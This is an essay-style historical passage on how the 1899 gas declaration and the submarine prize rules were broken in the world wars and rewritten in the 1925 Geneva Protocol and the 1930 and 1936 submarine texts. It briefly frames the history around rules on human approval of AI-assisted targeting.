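# How restraints in war have been restored after wars broke them, and whether rules on approving force could be

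## What it means for a wartime restraint to be lost and restored

A wartime restraint is a limit on how states and armies use force in war. Some restraints forbid a weapon, such as poison gas. Others protect civilians or hospitals, or specify who must agree before anyone opens fire. Restraints come from treaties, custom, and the orders governments give their own forces.

Large wars have broken many of these limits, and governments have later tried to restore some of them. States rewrote the ban on gas in 1925, seven years after the end of the First World War, in which armies had broken it. After the Second World War, they took until 1977 to agree on a treaty against area bombardment, which means bombing a whole built-up area as one target instead of aiming at separate military objectives within it. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to help find and select targets, and some governments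 have rules on when a person must approve an attack. If a government dropped such a rule during a war, could anyone restore it afterwards?

### How restraints begin and end

A state that signs a treaty is usually not bound by it until it ratifies the treaty, or formally confirms its consent. This mattered when the Italian airman Giulio Gavotti carried out the first recorded bombing from an aeroplane on 1 November 1911, throwing hand grenades at Arab camps near Tripoli during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire. Neither side had ratified the 1907 rules on land warfare, as Bogliolo Piancastelli de Siqueira (2020) points out in *Governing from Above*, although the editors of the *American Journal of International Law* thought the rules bound both.

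States can also leave a treaty. *Hague Convention IV* (1907), the main treaty on land warfare before 1914, let a member withdraw on a year's written notice, so a government that wanted to be free of it during a war had to plan ahead. A treaty may also expire on a set date or stop binding its members when a specified event occurs. The Hague conferences produced examples of both.

A customary rule has no text for states to sign. Under the standard definition, given in the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), it exists where there is a general practice that states accept as law. If navies avoid a strait because it is shallow, their habit becomes a rule only if they think the law requires them to stay out. Custom matters most where no treaty applies. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva body that promotes the law of war, compiled the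 customary rules partly because a treaty may not apply in a conflict if the state concerned never joined it (ICRC 1995). A customary rule ends when enough states act against it and others come to accept the new conduct as lawful, since no state can withdraw from it by letter.

Internal orders are the easiest restraints to make because no foreign government has to agree to them. An early example is the Lieber Code, which the Union issued to its own army in the American Civil War. A government can cancel its own order overnight, even in secret, and can restore it without a peace conference. But if the order stays cancelled, no other state has a legal right to complain unless a treaty or custom imposes the same restraint.

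Approval rules mostly belong here. An approval rule sets out who in a government or army must agree before anyone uses force. A superior can loosen it by advance authorisation (also called pre-delegation), which lets a lower commander use force later without asking again. For automated weapons and targeting systems, the rule may also specify what the machine can start by itself. With a "human in the loop", the system acts only after a person starts or approves the action. Under human monitoring, the system starts the action, and a person watches and may stop it.

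The three kinds overlap in practice because soldiers mostly encounter the law as orders. Article 1 of *Hague Convention IV* required its members to give their armies instructions that matched the treaty's rules. A government can therefore make a treaty ineffective without leaving it by changing those instructions.

### Violation and erosion

Soldiers break the laws of war in every war, and most of those laws survive. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, explained why in its 1986 judgment on American military activities against Nicaragua. *Customary International Law in the Nicaragua Case* (1989) quotes the passage in which the Court asked whether states had generally treated contrary conduct as a breach of the rule or as a sign of a new one. The Court did not require perfect obedience. If a government breaks a rule but defends itself by citing an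 exception within it, the defence confirms the rule, whether or not the excuse is valid.

A violation in this sense leaves the restraint in force. The offender hides the act, denies it or makes excuses, and other states protest. Erosion happens when a restraint stops limiting conduct. Open violation may become so common that commanders plan for it and neutral states stop objecting. Lawyers may reinterpret the rule until it no longer covers what it was meant to prevent. For example, a ban on shelling undefended towns prohibits little if one rifle makes a town "defended". A government may also formally repeal the rule, which is how internal orders usually end.

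Violation is often hard to tell from erosion during a war, because the same attack can be either, depending on how others respond. The Court's test is also limited for the cases ahead, because it measures a rule's legal standing and counts excuses in the rule's favor. A rule can keep that standing through a war in which every army ignores it.

### Three questions about any restoration

For that reason it helps to ask separate questions about a restraint that a war has broken.

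1. Did states, or the government concerned, write the rule down again as a binding rule? This is restoration in text.
2. Did those able to break the rewritten rule obey it in a later war? This is restoration in conduct.
3. Was anyone punished for breaking it, or otherwise held to it?

Suppose two neighbouring states, Arvia and Belmor, each own dams above the other's farmland and have a treaty against opening them in war. When war comes, Arvia opens a dam to stop an advancing column, and Belmor does the same a week later. After the peace, they sign a longer and stricter treaty. Twelve years later they fight again, and both flood the valleys within a month. No court tries the engineers who opened the dams, and neither government compensates the flooded villages. The new treaty restored the restraint only on paper.

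The words "those able to break it" exclude states that had no means of breaking the limit. If an earthquake had destroyed Belmor's dams before the second war, its compliance would be no evidence about the treaty. Even a state with full reservoirs may hold back because flooding would block its own advance, or because it fears retaliation. Obedience in a later war therefore shows that the limit held, but showing that the rule played a part requires further evidence, such as records of what commanders considered and why they refused.

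Being held to a rule can mean a criminal trial, dismissal or a bill for damages. *Hague Convention IV* made a state that violated its regulations liable to pay compensation, and responsible for everything its soldiers did, but set up no court to decide such claims. How much being held to a rule matters to the rule's survival is open to dispute. Von Bernstorff and Mensching (2023), in *The dark legacy of Nuremberg*, argue that a court can in effect abolish a rule by failing to enforce it during and after massive violations, which they call "judicial desuetudo". Their example is the Nuremberg tribunal's silence on bombing. This goes further than the International Court's test, which looks at how states treat a breach and does not require a conviction. Many rules in the law of war have survived with very few trials. Still, a government that expects no consequences has one less reason to obey,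 so it is worth asking whether anyone was held to the rule.

### The Hague rules of 1899 and 1907

The baseline for most of what follows is a group of agreements from two peace conferences at The Hague. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called the first, which twenty-six mostly European states attended in 1899. He wanted to slow the growth of armaments, but by the time the delegates arrived, the agenda had shifted towards arbitration and the laws of war. The second conference, in 1907, revised the agreements from the first.

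Both conferences adopted regulations for land warfare. These opened their chapter on fighting with the principle that a belligerent's right to choose means of injuring the enemy "is not unlimited", and they banned poison and poisoned weapons. Under a separate agreement, the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* of 1899, members agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. This wording did not cover gas released from cylinders in trenches, since cylinders are not projectiles, and arguably did not cover shells that scattered steel splinters as well as gas, since these had more than one object. It was debatable whether the general ban on poison covered these cases.

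Germany, France and Russia had all joined the declaration against projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases by 1900. Britain joined in 1907, and the United States never did. The Dutch government's treaty register, which gives these dates, records no withdrawals, and Ethiopia joined as late as 1935. A list of parties therefore reveals little about how much a restraint affects conduct.

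The 1899 *Convention (II) with Respect to the Laws and Customs of War on Land* prohibited the attack or bombardment of towns and other places "which are not defended". This suited armies on foot, which could march into a town that offered no resistance and had no reason to shell it first. Other articles required commanders to try to warn the authorities before a bombardment, and to spare hospitals, churches and buildings used for art, science or charity as far as possible, unless the defenders were using them for military purposes.

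At the 1899 conference, the subcommission on bombing from the air at first backed a permanent ban almost unanimously, with only Britain against and Romania reserving its position. A week later Captain Crozier, of the American delegation, asked to reopen the matter. According to Bogliolo Piancastelli de Siqueira, Crozier argued that nobody yet knew what balloons could do, and that a perfected one might strike at the decisive point of a battle and so prove more humane than existing weapons. He proposed limiting the ban to five years. Colonel Gilinsky of Russia tried for ten and failed, and the delegates unanimously agreed to *Declaration (IV,1)*, which banned launching bombs from balloons or by "other new methods of a similar nature" for five years.

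The ban expired in 1905, and by the time Belgium proposed renewing it in 1907, several powers had changed sides. Britain, which now saw aircraft as a threat to its naval dominance, supported renewal. Russia, which had proposed the original ban eight years earlier but had since lost most of its fleet to Japan, opposed it. France and Germany had made progress with airships and did not want to give them up. The renewal passed by 28 votes to 8 and was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met. The Dutch register for the *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons* (1907) lists ratifications by Britain and the United States in 1909, but none by Germany, France, Russia, Italy or Japan. The governments' positions seem to have followed their military prospects fairly closely, and a prohibition that omitted most of the powers likely to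 build air forces could not restrain much.

France and Russia preferred to bring aircraft under the existing rule on towns. The delegates therefore added three words to Article 25 of the land regulations, so that it now forbade the bombardment of undefended places "by whatever means". The change passed unanimously, but the test of whether a place was defended came from land warfare and barely worked for aircraft. An airman cannot march into a town to find out whether it will resist, and he may not be able to see what he is bombing. There was also no agreement on whether a few soldiers, or an aerodrome some miles away, made a whole city "defended". James Garner, an American international lawyer, later called the distinction illogical and impracticable. In 1911 the Institute of International Law, a private association of jurists, tried another formula, which permitted aerial warfare if it exposed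 peaceful people to no greater danger than war on land or at sea. Under this formula, airmen could put civilians in greater danger if armies or navies did so.

### Distinction, reprisal and reciprocity

Article 25 drew on an older idea, distinction, which is the duty to direct attacks at military objectives and not at civilians or civilian property. The regulations did not state it as a general rule. But in a speech quoted by von Bernstorff and Mensching, the Belgian delegate Auguste Beernaert told the 1907 conference that harming populations who took no part in military operations was forbidden, and that Article 25 rested on this principle. His French colleague Louis Renault said that an army may try to destroy an arsenal or a barracks, but not a hospital, whether it attacks with a cannon or from a balloon. A lawful attack on the arsenal may still kill people who live beside it, and much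 of the later argument about bombing concerns how many such deaths the law should tolerate.

A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act done to make an enemy stop its own unlawful acts. In the invented war above, Belmor might open its dam and announce that it will close it as soon as Arvia closes its own. In principle, this purpose distinguishes a reprisal from revenge. In practice, each side tends to say that the other started it, and an act that one government calls a reprisal looks to its enemy like a new crime that warrants a reprisal in return. A government that claims reprisal concedes that its act needs an excuse, which helps preserve the rule in law even though the valley is still flooded.

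Reciprocity is the broader idea that one side's restraint depends on the other's. Part of it is calculation. Von Bernstorff and Mensching cite a remark in a British air force file about the bombing instructions of 1939. The writer doubted the instructions would last but added that "we obviously cannot be the first to take the gloves off". Mutual fear of this kind can hold two armies to a rule that neither much likes, but the restraint can fail in a day once one army believes the other has stopped following the rule.

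Lawyers have also written reciprocity into treaties. A state may join with a no-first-use reservation, a statement that it will no longer be bound towards an enemy that breaks the treaty first. This turns a ban on using a weapon into a promise not to use it first. By contrast, Article 1 of the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* commits its members to respect it "in all circumstances".

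The Hague agreements bound their members only in wars where every belligerent was a member. One small ally that had not joined *Hague Convention IV* could therefore release all the other belligerents from it, and the gas declaration ceased to bind as soon as a non-member entered the war on either side. The main European powers that went to war in 1914 had all joined the gas declaration, so it bound them at the outset. By its own terms it lapsed when the United States, which had not joined, entered the war in April 1917, if not before. By then both sides had been using gas for about two years.

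## The gas ban broken in 1915 and rewritten in 1925

The gas declaration of 1899 failed within nine months of the outbreak of war in 1914. German gunners tried chemical shells near Neuve Chapelle in October 1914 and against the Russians at Bolimów in January 1915, but the chemicals had no effect, according to *Gas Warfare*, an article in the scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers directed by the chemist Fritz Haber instead released chlorine from almost 6,000 steel cylinders along about six kilometres of front north of Ypres in Belgium. The wind carried it into trenches held by French and Algerian troops, who had no protection. Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* reports estimates of 150 to 168 tonnes of chlorine.

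Estimates of the dead vary widely. Hughes (2015), in the British newspaper *The Independent*, gives 5,000 killed and 10,000 injured at Ypres, while Scientific American's *A War of Poison Gas, 1915* gives just over 1,000 French dead. The higher figure should be treated with caution because the Allies publicised the attack as an atrocity. For the whole war, the military historian Simon Jones puts the number of gas victims at about half a million, and Hughes puts it at a million. Jones (2015), in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, adds that fear and propaganda have clouded the subject ever since. British official figures list 180,983 soldiers gassed, of whom 6,062 (about 3.3 per cent) died. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history of the ban drawn largely from League of Nations archives, notes that documents declassified later showed whole categories of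 casualties missing from the official count.

### The excuse and the spread

Germany's legal excuse was that the 1899 declaration covered only projectiles. The separate ban on poison in the rules for land warfare was harder to evade. According to Zanders, "poison" came to mean natural substances during the nineteenth century, and people began to call the products of the chemical industry "asphyxiating" or "deleterious" gases. The delegates of 1899 adopted the poison article without discussion but argued at length over the gas declaration, as if the two dealt with different things. This made it possible to argue that the poison ban did not cover chlorine.

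Germany's second defence was that France had used gas first. An official press report of 25 June 1915, reproduced in *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* (1915), made this claim and printed a French War Ministry memorandum dated 21 February, two months before Ypres. The two defences were hard to reconcile, since a government that had acted lawfully would not need to show that the enemy began it. But both assumed that some rule against gas existed. Under the International Court's later test, such excuses help to preserve a rule.

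The rule did little to restrain conduct, and it eroded within three years. British troops released chlorine of their own at Loos in September 1915, and before the war ended all the main armies had used gas. The German excuse no longer mattered once armies moved from cylinders to gas shells, which were exactly what the 1899 delegates had meant to ban. By 1918, according to Zanders, the highest levels of command had delegated the use of gas shells to battlefield commanders, which is advance authorisation as described in the first section. Soldiers had come to regard gas as one more nuisance alongside rain, rats and shelling. When the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed against gas in February 1918, both sides questioned its motives. By the end of the war the United States, which had never joined the declaration, was making as much gas as Britain and France combined.

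### A ban for Germany alone

The victors began rebuilding the ban on gas by imposing it only on the defeated countries. Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles (1919) forbade Germany to manufacture or import asphyxiating, poisonous and other gases, and materials intended for making, storing or using them. Article 172 gave the German government three months to disclose how it had made its explosives and toxic substances during the war. Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria accepted similar terms in their own treaties.

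The motives included both security and commerce. Germany nearly monopolized the world dyestuffs market and led in pharmaceuticals, and the same industry had given it an advantage in gas for most of the war. On 28 April 1919 Britain proposed that Germany hand over all the chemical processes it had used for war production, with drawings of the plants and reports of research. President Woodrow Wilson opposed the proposal, suspecting an attempt to take trade secrets. American chemical firms then lobbied for it in the name of national security, although the leading ones had shown little interest in making gas during the war, when gas contracts paid less than other war work. The compromise kept Germany's duty to disclose but dropped the proposed right to inspect its plants, and none of the Allies gave up its own gas.

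Two passages in this one-sided arrangement had consequences that the drafters probably did not intend. Article 171 opened by describing the use of gas as "prohibited", without naming the law that prohibited it. The introduction to the military clauses presented Germany's disarmament as the beginning of a general limitation of armaments. Members of the League of Nations, which the same treaty created, had therefore signed a text that treated gas as already illegal, and small states could ask why the ban should apply only to Germany.

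### The League's officers and Lord Robert Cecil

The League's founding Covenant did not give it the task of rewriting the laws of war, and few officials wanted it to take that on. Some delegates thought an organisation meant to end war should not waste effort regulating it. Others had seen the Hague rules fail and concluded that such rules might give the victor a case against the loser but would not spare anyone suffering.

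In July 1920 Britain nevertheless put a question about gas to the League's Council, which the great powers dominated. Zanders credits this move to Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician who had helped to design the League. The question went to the Permanent Advisory Commission, which consisted entirely of officers from the states on the Council. The commission answered that gas was "a fundamentally cruel method of carrying on war", but no crueller than certain other common methods if armies used it only against combatants. Against anyone else it would be "barbarous and inexcusable". The commission also advised that limits on peacetime production would not prevent use in war, that nobody could ban laboratory research, and that a prohibition on use was a matter for international law, not for the commission.

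France argued that the Council had no power to go beyond existing law, but conceded that it had to express some opinion because the press had seen the agenda. The Council condemned the use of gas and asked the officers to study how to control gas production. During the same discussion, the commission's president admitted that nobody could confine gas to a well-defined area, which undermined his colleagues' distinction between soldiers and everyone else.

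Cecil used this admission a year later. By then a delegate for South Africa in the League's Assembly, he warned that new inventions might allow aircraft to destroy whole civilian populations with poison bombs. He proposed asking scientists to publish their discoveries about gas, on the theory that no state would gain much from a weapon that every other state understood. The League's committee on intellectual cooperation replied that it knew of no way to persuade scientists to do this. In 1922 Cecil asked for and got something more modest, a small committee to describe what chemical weapons would do to people, without explaining how to make them.

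That committee consulted chemists and bacteriologists and finished its report in 1924. It concluded that nobody had solved the problem of protecting civilians, and that a hostile neighbour with a large chemical industry could prepare a gas attack in secret. The report was meant to inform the public, but the League never officially released it. Cecil had still strengthened the case against gas by shifting the debate from soldiers to civilians. Defenders of gas could compare its death rate among soldiers with that of shrapnel, but they had a weaker answer when asked about a city whose inhabitants had no masks.

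### Washington, 1921–22

The new rule itself came from outside the League. President Warren Harding invited the naval powers to Washington in November 1921 to limit their fleets, and the conference set up small subcommittees on gas, aircraft and the laws of war. The gas subcommittee had members from the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan and kept no minutes. On 6 January 1922 it reported conclusions that came close to legalising the weapon:

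- No nation could risk an agreement that an unscrupulous enemy might break.
- High explosives also give off harmful gases, so men found gassed after the first battle could become a pretext for abandoning the ban.
- Industry used several war gases in peacetime, which made limits on their manufacture impracticable.
- The only workable limit was a ban on using gas against cities and other large groups of non-combatants, with no limit on its use against armed forces.

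The members from the United States, Britain and France, the three countries that knew gas best, insisted that it resembled older weapons such as shrapnel and machine guns. If the conference had accepted their advice, a gas attack like the one at Ypres would have been lawful.

The American delegation rejected a subcommittee's conclusions, although the subcommittee's American members had supported them. Harding had appointed an advisory committee to represent prominent American organisations, so that the delegation would hear from more than military experts. This committee wanted to abolish chemical warfare and classed it with poisoning wells. Elihu Root, a former Secretary of War and of State, turned its opinion into a draft article. He wrote that the "general opinion of the civilized world" had justly condemned gas and that treaties binding most civilised powers had already prohibited it.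 He cited the Hague agreements and Article 171 of the Versailles treaty, using a clause that the victors had imposed on Germany as evidence of a rule for everyone.

The other four delegations accepted the text with minor changes, and it became Article V of a treaty on submarines and noxious gases signed on 6 February 1922. The American Senate consented the following month by 72 votes to none. But France objected to the articles on submarines and refused to ratify, and the treaty needed all five ratifications to enter into force. That also blocked the invitation the United States had promised to send to every other state. Colombia suggested that the League draw up a convention of its own. Norway's delegate replied that humankind could abolish war but not make it humane, and the Assembly passed the matter to a commission. The substance of Article V took effect only in Central America, where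 five states adopted it in a convention that came into force in November 1924.

### Geneva, May and June 1925

By then gas was no longer on the League's agenda. It came up again at a conference on the arms trade, which opened in Geneva on 4 May 1925 with forty-four delegations. The League badly wanted the United States to take part, since an earlier arms-trade treaty had collapsed when Washington declined to ratify it. On 7 May the head of the American delegation, Congressman Theodore Burton, proposed banning the export of gases intended for war. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski of Poland immediately asked the conference to treat bacteriological weapons in the same way.

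An export ban would have let states with large chemical industries keep their gas while preventing states without them from buying any. The draft convention allowed exports of arms whose use international law did not prohibit, so the delegates also had to decide whether the law prohibited gas. Ten years after Ypres, the government lawyers on their legal committee could not agree whether the rule broken there still existed or had ever existed. A Polish member regarded the unratified Washington treaty as a moral condemnation that still had to become law, while a Hungarian colleague argued that Article 171 already bound every party to the Versailles treaty. On 20 May the committee sent a list of options back to the conference.

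The military committee took up the matter on 26 May and agreed almost at once that a trade ban was worth little without a ban on use. It recommended holding a special conference later, partly in the hope that Soviet Russia, which had stayed away from Geneva, might attend. On 5 June a Swiss delegate, Colonel Lohner, objected to the delay and argued that the Geneva conference could immediately recognise that international law prohibited gas. Burton agreed, pointing out that more than forty states were already present and that Article V of the Washington treaty gave them a text to use. He added that President Calvin Coolidge was ready to call a conference himself if they would not act. Almost every state that spoke supported Burton and the Swiss. Norway repeated that the League should abolish war rather than regulate it, but promised not to obstruct the others.

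The drafting committee left out bacteria. When its text came up on 8 June, Sosnkowski appealed at length to restore them, arguing that germ weapons were cheap, easy to produce in secret and impossible to contain once released. Burton had no instructions on the subject and accepted the amendment immediately. Zanders shows that the proposal had started as an unopposed technical addition and mattered much more once the text became a general prohibition. Poland wanted bacteria included because typhus, cholera and influenza had killed hundreds of thousands of people there during the First World War and the wars with Russia, and because the international press carried rumours in 1924 and 1925 of a Soviet germ-weapons programme. The conference approved the final text unanimously, and delegates signed it on 17 June.

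### What the Protocol requires

The one-page Geneva Protocol opens by repeating, almost word for word, Root's language about the general opinion of the civilised world. The members then accept the prohibition on gas, extend it to bacteriological methods, and agree "to be bound as between themselves". The text is printed in *Geneva Protocol* (1925), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation.

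The 1925 ban was in one respect better drafted than the 1899 declaration. It covers the use in war of gases "and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices", so it no longer matters whether the gas comes from a shell, a cylinder or an aircraft. A non-member's entry into a war also no longer releases the members from their duties to each other.

The Protocol prohibits only the use of the weapons it covers, leaving states free to develop, make and store them. NTI notes that it has no verification system and that its terms do not cover civil wars. Because it binds members only in their dealings with one another, a government could use gas against a non-member state, or against rebels in a colony, without breaking it. Zanders reads the words "as between themselves" as making the Protocol a contract, so that a member attacked with gas by another member may reply in kind even if it made no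 reservation.

Many governments did not want to rely on that reading, so they put it in writing. France, which ratified in May 1926 according to NTI, declared that the ban bound it only towards other parties, and would no longer bind it towards any enemy whose forces or allies ignored the ban. The Soviet Union attached similar conditions in 1928, as did Britain in 1930.

Suppose two states, Carrow and Dunmere, have joined the Protocol, each with a reservation like the French one, and a third, Eskel, has never joined. If Carrow and Dunmere go to war, neither may use gas first, but if Dunmere's army fires gas shells, Carrow may fire them back. Carrow has promised Eskel nothing, so it may use gas against Eskel on the first day of a war. The reservation matters most when Eskel and Dunmere fight as allies. If Eskel's troops gas a Carrow regiment, Carrow may use gas against Dunmere as well, even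 though Dunmere has used none. Dunmere will probably call this a violation and claim the right to retaliate, and all three armies could be using gas within a week.

For that last case the reservations brought back part of the old weakness, in which one ally outside the rules could undo them for others. They also gave each government a reason to keep stocks of gas, since a right to reply in kind is useless to an army with nothing to reply with. On the other hand, it is doubtful that France would have ratified an unconditional promise in 1926, when Soviet Russia was still outside the treaty. (Most members have since withdrawn their reservations.)

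The Protocol came into general force on 8 February 1928, thirteen years after Ypres, and was stronger than the text that had failed. In the terms used earlier, this was restoration in text, which is separate from how far states obeyed it.

### The American Senate

The United States had proposed the ban, supplied its wording and signed it, but did not ratify it until 1975. Coolidge sent the Protocol to the Senate in January 1926. The Foreign Relations Committee reported on it favourably, but the Senate did not debate it until December, a year and a half after the signing. The Senate had voted on the 1922 treaty within two months of its signing, before opponents could organise.

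This time the treaty's opponents were ready, and General Amos Fries, head of the army's Chemical Warfare Service, led a campaign that brought together the chemical industry, the American Chemical Society and several veterans' groups. *U.S. Ratification Failure* records that the American Legion, the largest veterans' organisation, called gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". Not every member agreed. One claimed, in a speech reproduced by the document publisher Alexander Street, that he could win over 90 per cent of any Legion post to the treaty. Meselson's *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* also describes a National Association for Chemical Defense, formed to prevent ratification; the treaty's supporters had nothing comparable.

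The opponents' best argument was that gas killed a smaller share of its casualties than artillery did. EBSCO's reference article on the Protocol gives death rates of about 25 per cent for soldiers hit by artillery shells and 3 per cent for gas casualties. Senator James Wadsworth, chairman of the Military Affairs Committee, told the Senate that gas had been the "least cruel" weapon of the war. But the low death rate came largely from armies with masks and training, so it was a poor guide to how gas would affect civilians without either. Nobody yet had figures on long-term illness among the survivors. Meselson observes that the Protocol's supporters in the Senate seemed unprepared to make such points.

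The Protocol's supporters did have a letter from General John Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France. He warned that allowing any gas would open the way to the deadliest ones and to the poisoning of whole populations. But after the letter was read out, they mostly clarified the text and promised that the country would stay ready to wage gas warfare if attacked. After one day of debate on the Senate floor, they sent the Protocol back to committee to avoid defeat. It stayed there until President Truman withdrew it as obsolete in 1947. The American diplomat Benjamin Cohen later blamed isolationism and a fear of treaties from Geneva. Those probably played a part, since senators had approved nearly the same words in a treaty from Washington, but the delay and the lobby seem enough to explain the result.

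### Why the ban came back

Revulsion against gas helped restore the ban, but slowly and through particular people. It is the usual explanation, and Chambers puts it first in *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*. In the seven years after the armistice, it led to a law only when someone brought it to bear on the official talks, as the press did by watching the Council in 1920, Harding's advisory committee did in 1922, and Burton did in 1925. Officers who met in private recommended keeping gas. Even those who had been closest to it, such as the American veterans, were not united against it.

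The victors' interest explains the Versailles articles well but the Protocol poorly. France, Britain and the United States wanted to keep gas for themselves while denying it to Germany, and for some years they did. They contributed to the general ban largely by accident, by writing a sentence that others could quote back to them.

Chambers also mentions military scepticism about the value of gas. The committee records of 1920 and 1922 are evidence against this, since the officers there defended gas as a normal weapon. But gas had not decided any major battle, which its advocates blamed on crude equipment. A general who doubted its worth had little reason to oppose a treaty that let him keep his stocks and use them in retaliation. The promise was probably accepted more because it required little of armies than because of any considered judgement that gas was useless.

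The ban was probably agreed in 1925 because its text already existed. In late May the Geneva delegates were about to leave the question to another conference with no set date, as had happened with many earlier arms proposals. Within two weeks they had a treaty, because Burton could offer an article from the failed treaty of 1922 that the great powers had already signed and the US Senate had already approved. Without that earlier treaty, the ban might well have waited for the general disarmament conference of the 1930s, which produced no treaty.

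Not everyone who rebuilt the rule expected armies to obey it. When Root presented the gas article in Washington, he granted that governments would break such rules "in the stress of conflict". He trusted public opinion to punish them afterwards as severely as any criminal law. Neither the treaty he was presenting nor the Protocol that copied it made anyone responsible for punishing violations.

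## The submarine rules restored on paper and abandoned again, 1917 to 1946

The treaty from which Burton took his gas article in 1925 also contained rules on submarines, which never took effect. Governments rewrote them in 1930 and 1936, and by 1939 nearly every naval power had accepted them. Germany dropped them within months of the outbreak of war, and the United States did so on the day it entered.

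### What the rule asked of a submarine

Customary law on capture at sea, known as the prize or cruiser rules, treated a merchant ship as civilian even when it belonged to the enemy. A warship had to order it to stop and send a party aboard to check its papers and cargo. If the ship was an enemy's, or was carrying war supplies to one, the captors normally put a crew aboard and sailed it to port. They could sink it only if taking it to port was not feasible, and only after bringing the passengers and crew to safety. A ship that refused to stop or fought back lost this protection.

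A cruiser had the guns, speed and spare men to stop a merchant ship, search it and sail it home. A submarine had to surface to order a ship to stop, which exposed it, and a single hit from a small gun could leave it unable to dive. The merchant ship could also radio for help during the search. The submarine had too few men to sail a captured ship home and no room for passengers, so its commander usually had to sink the ship and leave people in open boats. During the First World War, Britain used ordinary-looking steamers with hidden guns to catch submarines that surfaced to obey the prize rules. The Naval Submarine League, an American association, writes that these rules made submarine warfare "a very inefficient means of commerce raiding".

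Some commanders managed to follow the rule. In October 1916 the German submarine U-53 stopped and sank several merchant ships in sight of the American coast. Nobody died, according to The Strategist's *100 years after the Great War arrived on America's doorstep* (2016), because the passengers and crews had time to leave. But American destroyers were close enough to pick them up, which was rarely the case in mid-Atlantic. Germany was also under pressure to follow the rule, having promised the United States in May 1916 to return to it after an earlier campaign of sinking ships without warning.

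Germany abandoned the promise on 1 February 1917 and began unrestricted submarine warfare. Its submarines sank merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning in large zones around the Allied countries. The naval historian Peifer judges that the campaign failed politically because it brought the United States into the war just as war weariness and revolution threatened the Allied war effort.

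The prize rules also constrained Germany more than Britain, whose surface fleet could cut off Germany's trade without sinking ships. Alongside the submarine campaign, *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* cites the German Health Office's claim that the blockade caused 730,000 deaths. The German government may have had reason to exaggerate that number. Still, the rules protected sailors but not the people who went hungry ashore, so Germany had less reason than Britain to value them.

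### The rule written down again, 1922 to 1936

The Washington treaty of 1922 was the strictest attempt. It required a submarine that could not follow the old rules to let the merchant ship go. Anyone who broke the rules could be tried as if for piracy, even if a superior had ordered the attack. The signatories also acknowledged that submarines could not in practice attack trade lawfully, and agreed among themselves not to use submarines for that purpose. The treaty never became law because France refused to ratify it.

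In 1930 the naval powers agreed to weaker rules, which left out the piracy clause and the ban on using submarines against trade. Article 22, the only article in Part IV of the London Naval Treaty, required submarines to follow the same law as surface ships. No warship could sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if nearby land or another vessel made them safe in the existing weather.

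A 1937 press article in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, suggests that Article 22 would have won general acceptance if it had stood alone. But it was part of a treaty on fleet sizes that France and Italy could not accept as a whole. That treaty expired on 31 December 1936, but Article 22 remained in force because the next article set no time limit on it, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*.

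Germany had meanwhile made an unusually firm promise to follow the submarine rules. During naval talks with Britain in June 1935, its representatives accepted them "irrespective of whether they are adhered to by all other Powers", as the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament (Hansard, 1935). France and Britain had made their acceptance of the gas ban depend on whether other states observed it.

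On 6 November 1936 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan separated the rule from the dispute over fleets by signing a short protocol that copied Article 22 word for word and was open to every state. Papers Past's *Protocol Signed* reported an agreement "to humanise submarine warfare". Germany joined on 23 November and the Soviet Union in February 1937. The UK Government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare*, the official list of parties, lists 46 states by January 1939. They include Switzerland, Nepal and the Holy See, whose compliance was never in doubt, but also all the main submarine powers of the coming war.

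The 1936 text did not settle whether a ship still counted as a merchant ship if it carried guns or reported submarines by radio. It also did not make anyone responsible for punishing breaches.

### Germany and Britain leave the rule, 1939–40

German submarines began the war in September 1939 with orders to follow the prize rules, although one of them sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning on the first day of war with Britain. Over the following months, each government took steps that the other could cite to justify going further. According to the judgment of the Nuremberg tribunal, the Allied court that later tried the leading Nazis, the British Admiralty armed merchant ships, sent many of them in convoys under escort, and told them to report any submarine they sighted, which made them part of the navy's warning system. On 1 October 1939 the Admiralty announced that it had also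 told them to ram submarines if possible.

In October 1939 the German navy allowed attacks without warning on armed merchant ships, and soon afterwards on nearly all British ones. In November Germany warned neutral governments that their ships were no longer safe in the waters around Britain, and from January 1940 its submarines sank neutral ships without warning in parts of those waters. By August 1940 it had declared a total blockade. Britain had also gone beyond arming its merchant ships. On 8 May 1940, during the fighting in Norway, the Admiralty ordered its forces to sink on sight all vessels in the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark, according to BooksRun's *Doenitz at Nuremberg, a reappraisal*.

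The German navy disguised some torpedo sinkings as mine losses. Defence counsel told the tribunal on 16 July 1946 that this was ordinary deception, which sent British minesweepers to places where a submarine had been and submarine hunters to places where there were only mines (transcript, Harvard Law School, 1946). The disguise also made it harder for neutral governments to prove a breach. At least in the early months, Germany treated the rule as awkward to break openly.

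### The American order of 7 December 1941

At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, head of the US Navy, sent the order "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare". The time and wording come from HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, which reviews the main study of the decision, written by the American submariner Joel Holwitt.

The order was not a reprisal. A Japanese submarine had sunk an unarmed American merchant ship, the *Cynthia Olson*, within minutes of the attack on Pearl Harbor, which could have been grounds for one. But *Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt 2009) finds that Washington probably did not know of the sinking and had planned to issue the order whatever Japan did. Stark and his staff had worked out the policy almost entirely without civilian officials. It contradicted public statements by the president and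 the State Department, and it adopted the same practice over which the United States had gone to war in 1917.

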